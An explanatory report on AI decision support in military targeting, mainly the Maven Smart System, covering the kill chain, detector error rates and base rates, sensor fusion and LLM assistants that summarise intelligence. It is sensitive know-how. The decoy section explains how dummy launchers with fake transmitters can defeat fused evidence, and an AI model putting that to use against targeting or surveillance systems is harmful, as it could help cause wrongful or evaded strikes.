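# AI decision support in military command systems: how information, options and human authorisation are divided

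## What AI command software does and the terms for describing it

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) for military command is software that uses AI to gather, interpret and present information to decision-makers, and often to propose actions. Armed forces use such systems for supply and maintenance as well as combat, but most of the public argument is about targeting, which means finding things to attack, choosing how to attack them and ordering the strike. The best documented example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), the US military's main AI-enabled command and targeting software. The American company Palantir builds it, and NATO has also bought it.

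Command and control is much older than AI-DSS. The term covers a commander's authority over assigned forces and the staff, procedures and communications used to exercise it. No commander of a large force sees the whole battlefield, so staff officers collect reports, keep a map, work out what the force could do next and write the orders. An AI-DSS does part of that staff work.

The person who authorises a strike may be a general or a far more junior officer to whom a general has delegated the decision. In *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the U.S. Air Force expects enemies to disrupt its communications, so it wants leaders at every level to be able to decide and act on the commander's intent when they lose contact with headquarters.

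### The targeting cycle

US joint doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describes targeting as a cycle of six phases. The commander first issues objectives and guidance. The staff then studies the enemy's systems, develops individual targets and ranks them by priority. Planners weigh the available weapons and other capabilities against those targets, and the commander decides and assigns forces. Units then plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess the results, which inform the next cycle. Some phases run at the same time. Subordinate commands propose targets for the priority list in a formal step called target nomination.

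The execution phase contains a shorter sequence, which soldiers often call the kill chain. An appendix to the U.S. Army's *ATP 3-60* lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. As an example, suppose a headquarters believes that an enemy has hidden a few mobile missile launchers among the ordinary trucks on a busy road network.

- Find: an analyst or a computer-vision model notices a long vehicle under some trees.
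- Fix: the staff establishes where it is and what it is. Italy, in a reservation attached to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, places positive identification at this step for short-notice strikes.
- Track: sensors keep hold of the vehicle as it moves.
- Target: the staff picks a weapon, checks the restrictions that apply and obtains approval.
- Engage: a unit carries out the strike.
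- Assess: somebody finds out whether the thing that burned was a launcher.

How much time a staff has for all this depends on whether it planned the strike. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule a strike or keep one on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24-hour period. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. A planner can schedule a strike on the launchers days ahead if they return to the same shed each night, and a bridge can become an urgent target in an hour.

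The planned route for air strikes is slow. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a 72-hour cycle that routinely handles hundreds of targets. Guidance takes the first 12 hours and target development the next 24. The staff then matches targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, escorts and refuelling tankers, and sends out the finished order about 12 hours before the flying day begins. Commanders keep only a small number of aircraft on alert for dynamic targets. A commander who wants several dozen listed targets struck tomorrow has too many for the alert aircraft and has missed the planning deadline. This repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as one of the paper's authors saw at first hand.

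Practice is less orderly than doctrine. Odom, a retired US brigadier general, reports in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that Army divisions in large exercises uniformly discard their deliberate plan on the day and strike dynamically. The divisions also do not record damage from the two kinds of strike separately, so they cannot tell which process produced it.

The same confusion appears in claims about AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count the work of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, an early adopter of MSS, as a success in deliberate targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes an assessment that compares the same corps with a cell for time-critical targets in the Iraq war. Evidence that AI saves days of staff work on a planned target list is weak evidence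 that it helps catch a launcher before it drives off, and vice versa.

### Six functions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that there is "no single, clean definition" of an AI decision support system (AI-DSS). They define it by six functions, all of which a system must perform.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in many kinds of data in near real time and links them in one knowledge base | Sensor reports, imagery, weather, orders, social media, military chat |
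| Generate | Produces information that fits a user's role | For an officer who coordinates artillery: likely threats, their priority, and the units best able to engage them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A staff rearranges its steps so that several run in parallel |
| Automate | Performs steps that carry out a decision | After a human approves, MSS transfers target data and fire orders to artillery units |
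| Share | Gives other authorised users the same knowledge base, in whole or part | Filtering by classification before an ally receives it |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | MSS connects to AFATDS, which the Army and Marine Corps use to command artillery |

Much of this is ordinary data engineering. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked at two jobs beyond MSS's established targeting role, ammunition resupply and the air tasking cycle. They concluded that the main obstacle in both was getting at the data rather than writing the software. Much of that data sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats.

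The "automate" and "interface" rows of the table include steps that come after the decision. Once a person has approved a target, the software that presented it also sends the order to the guns, so "decision support" describes only part of what such a system does.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines a decision-support system more broadly, as any system that describes a situation, predicts what will happen or recommends an action. This includes a tool that only alerts an operator when a wanted person's phone reaches a certain address, which would not meet the six-function test, at least on its own. The broader definition is more useful for thinking about harm, because even a narrow tool can bring a person or vehicle to the attention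 of someone with the authority to strike.

### The contrast with autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It does not have to contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems over a simplified targeting cycle with four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, while decision-support systems can contribute to all four, although Blanchard and Bruun judge that their use for setting overall goals is still mostly an aspiration.

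People who deploy an autonomous weapon also decide earlier and in more general terms than people who use an AI-DSS. They may decide, for example, that the weapon can attack vehicles of a certain type within a certain area, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever it meets. People who use an AI-DSS decide about a particular vehicle at the time. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a truck for a launcher attacks the truck unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

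That difference is real, but it can depend on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which category a system belongs to. The same reasoning applies to command software with a direct link to artillery. It counts as decision support because approval is required before the fire order, and removing that requirement would not change its detection models or its map.

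### Translation, option generation, authorisation

The work between sensor and strike can be divided into three parts. Translation turns raw data into labelled objects on a map and into written summaries. Option generation proposes and ranks courses of action, which are ways to act on what the map shows, such as using a particular aircraft and weapon against a particular target. Authorisation is the decision, by a person with the legal and military authority, that an action may go ahead. In the invented case, translation puts a marker labelled "launcher" on the map. Option generation offers an aircraft and a rocket battery that could reach it, with the quicker one listed first. An officer then approves one of them or refuses both, which is the authorisation step.

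The division helps to locate errors. If a truck is wrongly labelled "launcher", the error is in translation, and choosing the weapon carefully will not correct it.

Real products do not keep these functions separate, partly by design. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of MSS, as CSIS describes them, a user picks a target that AI has detected, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effect, all in one interface. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, presented this as the system's great advance, because people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The "generate" function in CSET's list combines translation and option generation in one output, since the artillery officer receives the threats and the suggested units together. A system that ranks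 targets also influences what its user looks at before anyone proposes a strike.

The boundaries of authorisation are also unclear. Under US doctrine, a commander can delegate both target validation and approval of the priority list, so several people may have approved parts of a strike before an officer sees the final request.

"Decision support" is also a claim that vendors and armed forces make about themselves. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote on X in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Maven's engineers had set out to "build tools that amplify human judgment". These are statements of intent from people responsible for the system. CSIS goes further, claiming that MSS can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment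 quality". It infers this from the interface, which lets people validate AI labels. Other evidence is needed to establish how often and how well users do so.

### Maven from 2017 to late 2026

Maven's founder, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, knew Palantir's software before he worked on AI. According to Lawfare, he helped US forces in Afghanistan adopt the company's data platform in 2011, and the platform showed that they had raided one location at least 20 times. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with a narrower aim. Intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and Maven's engineers wanted computer-vision models to pick out the moments that deserved attention. By Stanley's account, the models worked but were of little use to analysts who still had to switch between eight disconnected screens. MSS grew out of the problem of disconnected screens. Project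 Maven remains the name of the wider programme, which includes the detection models that feed MSS.

Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI, and Palantir stepped in soon after. The XVIII Airborne Corps ran its first experiment with MSS in August 2020. The experiment did not go especially well, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. It was developed in between through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, where, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, frontline soldiers worked with a group of technology companies.

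Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract in May 2024 was to bring MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. NATO announced its purchase on 14 April 2025. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes his memo, in which he wrote that the change would bring "stable funding and resourcing". The memo also moved oversight of the system to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and tied it to Combined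 Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a larger effort to connect the sensors and command systems of all the US services and their allies.

The number of Maven users has risen fast, but the official figures are hard to reconcile. The head of the agency that then ran Maven's image analysis spoke of 20,000 active users in 2025. In May 2026 Stanley told Congress there were over 50,000 and mentioned a four-fold increase, without giving a baseline. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said there were over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January, before the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If Stanley and Mazol were counting the same thing, the number grew little from January to May and then doubled in four months.

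The total is also not a count of people who take part in strikes. The system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis tools, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), and Marines now file routine situation reports through it. The Marine Corps counted about 5,500 of its members as users in the month before an August training summit. Since 1 October, a new licence has opened MSS to every Marine command, including the reserves, on any network its members have permission to use. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the earlier licence covered only certain commands and a single secret-level network.

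In November the Coast Guard added MSS to its plan for the future force, saying that it "must drastically compress decision cycles and increase their accuracy" (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The office in charge of MSS had by then become the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Its website now names only its two most senior officials. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons would not say who was directing the MSS programme.

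## From sensor feeds to objects on a shared map

In 2024 US Central Command's copy of MSS drew on 179 data sources. CSIS takes that figure from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of Project Maven in 2026, and industry contacts told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources that can matter to a strike include drone video, satellite radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents, many of them in their own formats. Before MSS, analysts received some of this data as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor recalls that people spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. So the software first has to give every incoming report a time, a position and a source in a common format, so that a radar contact and a video frame can appear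 on the same map.

A person or a program then has to examine the images. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (2026) says that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for satellite imagery and maps, expects its intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. NGA took over Maven's image analysis in 2023.

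The first step is computer vision. People label objects in a large set of images, and developers train a model on them until it can find similar objects in new images. Each object the model finds becomes a detection, which MSS users see as a yellow box. Palantir's *Overhead CV Detection* sets out a standard record for a detection, with fields for the area it covers, the class of object, the model that produced it, the type of sensor, a confidence label (high, medium or low) and a link to one image. All of these fields are optional, so a live system may record fewer of them, and its developers may add others.

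According to CSIS, analysts validate the labels at this point, but they probably don't review them all. By May 2025, NGA was receiving millions of detections a day and using AI to help sift them (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). At ten seconds each, one million detections would take nearly 350 eight-hour shifts to check. Analysts presumably concentrate on the detections that somebody may want to act on. Checking labels can also catch a truck wrongly labelled "launcher", but not a launcher that the model missed, because it has no label to check.

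### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A detection model gives each possible object a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. MSS's models do this, as Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes. Developers or users set a threshold, and only objects that score above it appear as detections. A lower threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms.

How far to trust a detection depends on how common the object is in the area the model is searching. Suppose the road network in the launcher search carries 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. These numbers, like all the others in the launcher example, are invented. The detector flags 90% of the launchers, so it finds 18 and misses 2. It also flags 5% of the other 980 vehicles, which is 49 false alarms. Of the 67 flags, 18 are correct, or 27%.

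Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general form. The probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is the share of all vehicles that are flagged launchers, divided by the share that are flagged at all:

P(launcher | flag) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.27

The 0.02 is the base rate, the proportion of vehicles that are launchers. If the staff used the same detector at a depot where half the vehicles were launchers, 95% of its flags would be right. For the same reason, a score of 0.9 does not generally mean a 90% chance that the detection is correct. Developers can adjust a model's scores so that detections scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time on their test images, but that adjustment can fail on a road where launchers are much rarer than in the test set.

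Moving the threshold changes the balance between the two kinds of error. The middle row here is the case just described.

| Threshold (invented numbers) | Launchers flagged, of 20 | Launchers missed | False alarms, of 980 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 147 | 11% |
| Middle | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| High | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% |

The low threshold could suit a staff that only wants to know where to point a second camera, since a false alarm then wastes a minute of camera time. Using it to nominate targets would be reckless. The danger is that a detection made to direct a camera stays on the map and someone later uses it to nominate a target, without knowing which threshold produced it.

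### Matching and combining reports

NGA's director told Defense One (2025) that to distinguish combatants from non-combatants "you need to have layers", meaning several kinds of data. Sensor fusion combines these data into one estimate of what is where. The software or its user must first decide which reports concern the same vehicle.

On a busy road, position alone may not show which vehicle a sighting belongs to. Radar that picks out moving objects locates them only approximately, so Palantir's software stores each such contact with an ellipse whose longest and shortest radii are given in metres, according to the company's *MTI*. If the ellipse stretches 60 metres along a road where trucks drive 20 metres apart, the contact could belong to any of three or four trucks. Speed, direction and time help to narrow it down. Palantir's *Observation linking basics* explains that users can also record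 a match themselves, by linking a series of sightings to a known object or to another series that probably has the same source.

A series of sightings of the same object is called a track. Palantir's *Observation basics* distinguishes properties that should change from one sighting to the next, such as an aircraft's heading, from those that should stay fixed along the whole track, such as its tail number. Fixed properties save people from having to identify the object again at every sighting, but they also carry mistakes forward. If a launcher and an ordinary truck pass under a bridge together and the software continues the launcher's track with the truck, the label "launcher" may well stay on the track. The track would then show the truck's positions accurately but label them as the launcher's.

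If the matching is right, a second report can help a great deal. Suppose the staff intercepts a radio signal from one of the flagged vehicles, and a launcher is ten times as likely as an ordinary vehicle to send such a signal. Before the intercept, the odds that a flagged vehicle is a launcher are 18 to 49. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by ten, giving 180 to 49, so the probability that this vehicle is a launcher rises from 27% to 79%.

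This calculation requires the signal to be independent of the image within each type of vehicle. Ordinary trucks that the detector mistakes for launchers must be no more likely to send the signal than other ordinary trucks, and launchers that it detects must be no more likely to send it than other launchers.

An imagery report then arrives that describes a "probable launcher" at the same spot. Its writer looked at the same picture, saw the detector's box and repeated the label. The writer would have done so whether the vehicle was a launcher or a truck, so the report multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at 79%. Software that mistook the report for another independent clue of the same strength would calculate odds of 1,800 to 49, or 97%. The staff would then believe that the label had a 3% chance of being wrong, when the real chance was 21%.

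An analyst who takes a fresh look at the image adds information, because a person may notice wheels or cargo that the model ignored. A new image from another angle also adds information. Both are likely to add less than a different kind of sensor would, since a long pipe on a flatbed truck can look like a launcher in several images.

Because each detection links to its image, software can tell when two detections share a picture. This is harder with written reports. Palantir's *Intelligence*, the more general record for reports of all kinds, has fields for the type of intelligence, time, position and confidence, but none for the image that a writer relied on, though developers could add one. The same format requires developers to convert every source's confidence system to a scale from 1 to 5. This makes reports easier to sort, but a 4 from a detector and a 4 from an informant's handler look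 the same on screen. Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how much likelier each report would be if the vehicle were a launcher than if it were not, and a rating from 1 to 5 does not supply that.

### The object in the Ontology

This matching produces a stored object. Palantir's Ontology is a shared model of real-world objects, the links between them, and the actions that users or software may take on them. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?* compares the objects and links to nouns and the actions to verbs. In the launcher search, the object would be one vehicle, with properties such as type and location, and links to the detection, the radio intercept, the track and perhaps the enemy unit that owns it.

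Other programs can use the object, unlike a marker on a slide that shows the same vehicle at the same place. If an analyst changes "launcher" to "truck" in the Ontology, the correction can reach every display that draws on the object, whereas someone has to correct each copy of a slide separately. The common model also hides differences between the underlying databases. Palantir explains that a program that plots equipment can request any major item without its developers having to support tanks, Humvees and aircraft one by one.

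The vehicle and the plan to strike it have separate records. In Palantir's *Targetable Entity*, one physical object may be targeted many times, and each target must link to one such object. An officer who refuses a strike on the supposed launcher therefore need not remove it from the map, and another user could nominate it again the next day. Palantir defines a targetable entity as a physical asset "with military significance". Entering a truck in the database under this heading therefore presupposes a judgement about what it is, and that judgement may have started as a detector's uncertain classification.

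An officer who doubts an object's label needs to be able to check the evidence behind it. Palantir's target-management tool lets users attach detections, photographs and documents to a target, according to a company guide (Palantir, 2023). The company's Ontology also logs when someone made a decision and which version of the data and which application they used. After a mistake, this log can establish what information the staff had at the time. It is less useful for preventing mistakes, because it records a wrong label without correcting it.

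### How accurate the detectors are

There are few public figures for Maven's detectors, most of them old, and the word "accuracy" makes them harder to compare. In the invented case above, the detector classifies 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so one could call it 95% accurate even though nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong. By the same measure, a detector that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

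This ambiguity may lie behind two different accounts of Maven's early trials. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that the first algorithm sent to the Middle East identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy after a week. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, says that more than half of the detections by Maven's models in Somalia were wrong. The two accounts may also concern different places and objects. Yet Kraus also describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, so even a detector that is usually wrong can be useful if someone checks its detections.

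The most widely cited accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024 and are also outdated. Its algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center. In tests of object identification, human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps were right 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. Coverage of the 2026 war with Iran has repeated the 60% figure, though Tech Brew does give its date. None of these percentages comes with a false-alarm rate, so an officer cannot tell from them how often the system's flags are correct.

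NGA now makes a much stronger claim. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, it says Maven has helped US commands by, among other things, improving its models until they match or beat people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no figures. Such comparisons are difficult, and Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team had struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth spoke about the need to distinguish combatants from non-combatants, then gave a figure for speed, saying that Maven's models had cut their processing delay by 80% in a year.

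NGA has also begun to accredit detection models against common standards. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that it had approved two by May 2025, one of them in use in Maven, and was running a wider accreditation campaign until 21 July 2026. Accreditation is some evidence of quality, but outsiders cannot work out a model's error rate from it. The models have probably improved since 2024, but how much is not public. Manson's account of the recent work on Chinese ships is mixed. A model recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but in wider use there were many problems, and accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous collection of training images.

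### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's forces use a combat system called Delta, which has a video module named Vezha. In *What is the kill chain*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that Avengers, an AI platform inside Vezha, identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time and analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry also says that AI can save analysts up to 90% of the time they spend searching images and video for signs of the enemy.

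The 70% appears to be a detection rate, like the 90% in the invented example, which would mean the software misses three pieces of equipment in ten. The ministry does not explain how it counted the equipment that the software missed, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The missing false-alarm rate matters more than the difference between 70% and 90%. A detector with a 70% detection rate would find 14 of the 20 launchers on the invented road network. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other vehicles, 22% of the vehicles it flagged would be launchers. If it wrongly flagged 0.5%, the share would be 74%.

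Delta's users may also face an easier problem than someone looking for launchers on a civilian road. A larger share of vehicles is military near a front line that most civilians have left, so each flag is more likely to be correct. The same software could make more mistakes over a city behind the lines.

Ukraine's other advantage is its training data. Developers can train models on 5 million labelled frames from military missions, and the ministry regularly updates the collection, mainly with material from Delta. New camouflage or a new type of vehicle can therefore enter the training set soon after a drone films it. Maven's developers learned how much up-to-date local data matters when they used models in places other than where they had been trained.

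### New terrain, decoys and old entries

Much of Maven's early training video came from drones over the Middle East. When the US military tried the models in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30% or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine the models failed to recognise tanks and could not pick out objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores recovered after the Maven team gathered new satellite images and had the companies retrain their models, but this took time, which a military staff has least of in the opening days of a war.

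In the invented search, suppose that snow cuts the detection rate from 90% to 30% but does not change the false-alarm rate. The detector then finds 6 launchers instead of 18 and still raises 49 false alarms, so 11% of its detections are correct. The confidence scores on the screen may not reflect this, because a model can assign high confidence to an image unlike anything in its training set.

NGA has responded by shortening retraining. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER that lets troops build a detection model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. NGA has sent it to several exercises, including one in the Philippines. Retraining may not fix failures with simpler causes than a change of climate. Manson said a drop of ocean spray can be enough to interfere with tracking on a drone boat with a single camera.

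An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, lists decoys alongside snow and dense foliage among the things that hinder Maven. A good decoy is worse than an ordinary false alarm because it can fool several sensors at once. If the enemy adds 20 dummy launchers to the road network and the detector flags them as often as real ones, the share of flags that are right falls from 27% to 21%. If each dummy also carries a transmitter that sends the launchers' radio signal as often as a real launcher does, a flagged vehicle that sends the signal is a real launcher only 44% of the time, instead of 79%. The image and the intercept still come from separate sensors, but they are no longer independent evidence because the same deception can produce both.

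The last source of error is outdated information, which can mislead users even without enemy deception or a faulty model. A map can use similar symbols for a vehicle that a drone is filming now and a building that someone entered in a database years ago. Information about a mobile launcher can go out of date within minutes, while information about a building usually lasts much longer, so it is easy to forget that the building's use can change. Such a change reportedly preceded the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, where the coordinates were based on outdated intelligence, according to the Air Force Times.

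Shared software fixes one part of this problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that when staffs keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, copies at different commands stop matching, which risks strikes on civilians or friendly troops. With a single database, every command sees the same entry, even if it is out of date. Palantir's general intelligence record requires a time of report, so the software can at least display how old a report is. But a report filed this morning may rest on a photograph from last year, and the screen would still show this morning's date.

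## How language models summarise the situation and answer questions

Much of what a military staff knows comes from text rather than images, including informants' reports, transcripts of intercepted calls and situation reports from other units. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast amount of text to generate more text, can summarise these reports or answer questions about them. MSS gets its LLMs through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects the models to the Ontology.

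LLMs do some of this work before a user asks a question and some in response. Palantir's *Platform overview* describes automatic processes in which a model summarises, translates or classifies incoming text and picks out details such as names, so the results are ready when needed. A mistake in a stored result can do more damage than one in a conversation, because every later answer may draw on it.

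### One question, step by step

Suppose an officer in the launcher search types, "Which launchers have we seen near the northern bridge in the past week?" The steps below follow Palantir's public manuals for AIP, but the military may have configured MSS differently.

The model first receives the question, a prompt containing standing instructions from whoever built the assistant, and descriptions of the tools it can use. It learned nothing about this bridge in training. Palantir's *Blocks* says a model can access only what its builders provide.

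Next, the model turns the question into a query. Palantir's *Tools* lists six kinds of tool, including an object query that can filter objects by their properties, add up results and follow links between objects. For this question, the model might request vehicles labelled "launcher", within 10 kilometres of the bridge, last seen in the past seven days. Each condition depends on how the model interprets the question. "Near" could mean two kilometres or thirty, and the query may miss doubtful cases if the database labels them separately as "possible launcher". A builder can add a tool that lets the assistant stop and ask the user for clarification, but it only helps if the model calls it.

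The model can only request a query, which AIP then runs with the permissions of the officer who asked. If that officer has no clearance for radio intercepts, the results omit them, so two officers can ask the same question and get different answers without knowing why. This filter applies only when the software reads data. Palantir warns that such controls do not cover the model's output, so an answer to a cleared officer could repeat a restricted detail with no restriction attached. The company advises customers to add classification markings that stay with the data.

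The search then returns objects and documents. Palantir's *Retrieval context* describes two modes for documents, one that gives the model the full text and one that gives it only the K passages closest in meaning to the question, where K is a number such as 5 or 20. A similar limit applies when an assistant looks up objects by relevance instead of by filter. *AIP Agent Studio*, a thread on Palantir's user forum, gives the default as five objects. If eight are relevant, three never reach the model. One of those three might be a patrol's report that the vehicle was a logging truck, and the answer would read just as smoothly without it.

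Finally, the model writes its answer. According to Palantir's *Citations*, the answer links to its sources by default when the assistant draws on documents or Ontology objects that a builder has attached as context, but not when it draws on tools. The officer's question went through a tool, so the answer would have no links unless someone had instructed the assistant to add them. The officer can still select "View reasoning" under the answer, which may show that the model searched only 10 kilometres around the bridge.

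An assistant can also change the database if its builders give it a tool that edits the Ontology, either automatically or after the user confirms. Palantir says that in most designs the software makes a proposal and an operator decides whether to accept it. With automatic edits, a doubtful claim in the assistant's answer could appear as a label on every user's map.

### The tools in MSS and the evidence of their use

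CSIS quotes unpublished Palantir documents that name three LLM tools in MSS. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask for summaries or other analysis. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can use an organisation's own data and tools. Maven Logic lets non-programmers build and test functions that contain an LLM, such as one that reads each new report from an informant and fills in a form. The documents also describe a feature for sharing intelligence with allies, which includes an LLM-powered library of disclosure policy.

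The three tools closely resemble Palantir's commercial ones. Palantir's *AIP features* describes AIP Threads and AIP Logic in similar terms, and the quoted description of Maven Agent Studio nearly matches the one in Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio*, which covers the product formerly called AIP Agent Studio. The public manuals are therefore probably a fair guide to what the Maven tools can do, though readers can learn little from them about how officers use the tools.

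Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* describes a 2023 Palantir advertisement in which a military operator responsible for Eastern Europe learns of enemy forces near a border. The operator asks a chatbot for better pictures, gets a Reaper drone sent out, and then asks for possible responses and for help jamming the enemy's communications. Engadget observed that the operator did little more than go along with the chatbot, and that Palantir did not explain how it would stop the LLM from inventing facts. CSIS notes that the video showed capabilities Palantir was still planning. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 describes something closer to a working product. In its examples, MSS takes in detections from another company's AI or from drone sensors, and users can then query them in ordinary language.

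There is better evidence that LLMs have been part of MSS in war, but little evidence of what they did. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, acknowledged in March 2026 that US forces were using products from the AI company Anthropic in operations against Iran. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* relays a Washington Post report that Anthropic's model Claude was embedded in Maven, and that Maven was providing real-time targeting and target prioritisation. The report attributes the prioritisation to Maven as a whole. MSS also contains detection models and an algorithm that ranks weapons, so the report does not establish that Claude ranked targets.

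Sean Batir, who worked on these capabilities as Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, told Katrina Manson that LLMs can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from computer-vision models and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. None of these accounts includes a real question from an officer and the model's answer.

### Which models run in MSS

According to the latest public statements, MSS includes OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Its LLM was Claude until 2026. MSS runs on classified networks, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models there, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024.

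That ended when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contractual limits on military use. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Stanley said on 17 March that replacing Anthropic would take more than a month to start (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Three days later, a Marine colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in MSS (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

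On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster than both of them". A month later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, named xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron as replacements, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar was talking about the whole department, so Google's and Nvidia's models may or may not be available in MSS. He added that the people who build AI applications choose the models, so two MSS tools could run on different ones.

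Sankar said the change had no operational impact, but it could still have affected which errors the system makes. Palantir lets builders replace the model in many functions at once, and a prompt adjusted so that Claude reliably kept dates in its summaries might not have the same effect on Grok. Michael commented on speed and what users like. Neither man gave figures on accuracy.

### How a true summary can mislead

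In the launcher search, an LLM's summary could mislead an officer even if every sentence in it were true, although people worry most about LLMs inventing things. The reports, steps and numbers in this example are fictional. On Monday an informant's handler reports a possible launcher, and on Friday the officer asks about launchers near the bridge.

| Step | Text | What the reader can no longer see |
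|---|---|---|
| Handler's report, Monday | Possible launcher under trees north of the bridge, one source | |
| Database entry | Type: launcher. Place: north of bridge. Seen: Monday. Confidence: 2 of 5 | The word "possible" and the number of sources |
| Written summary, Friday morning | "A launcher was reported north of the bridge this week." | The confidence rating and the day |
| Answer to the officer, Friday | "Launcher: north of the bridge." | That this was only a report, and that it is old |

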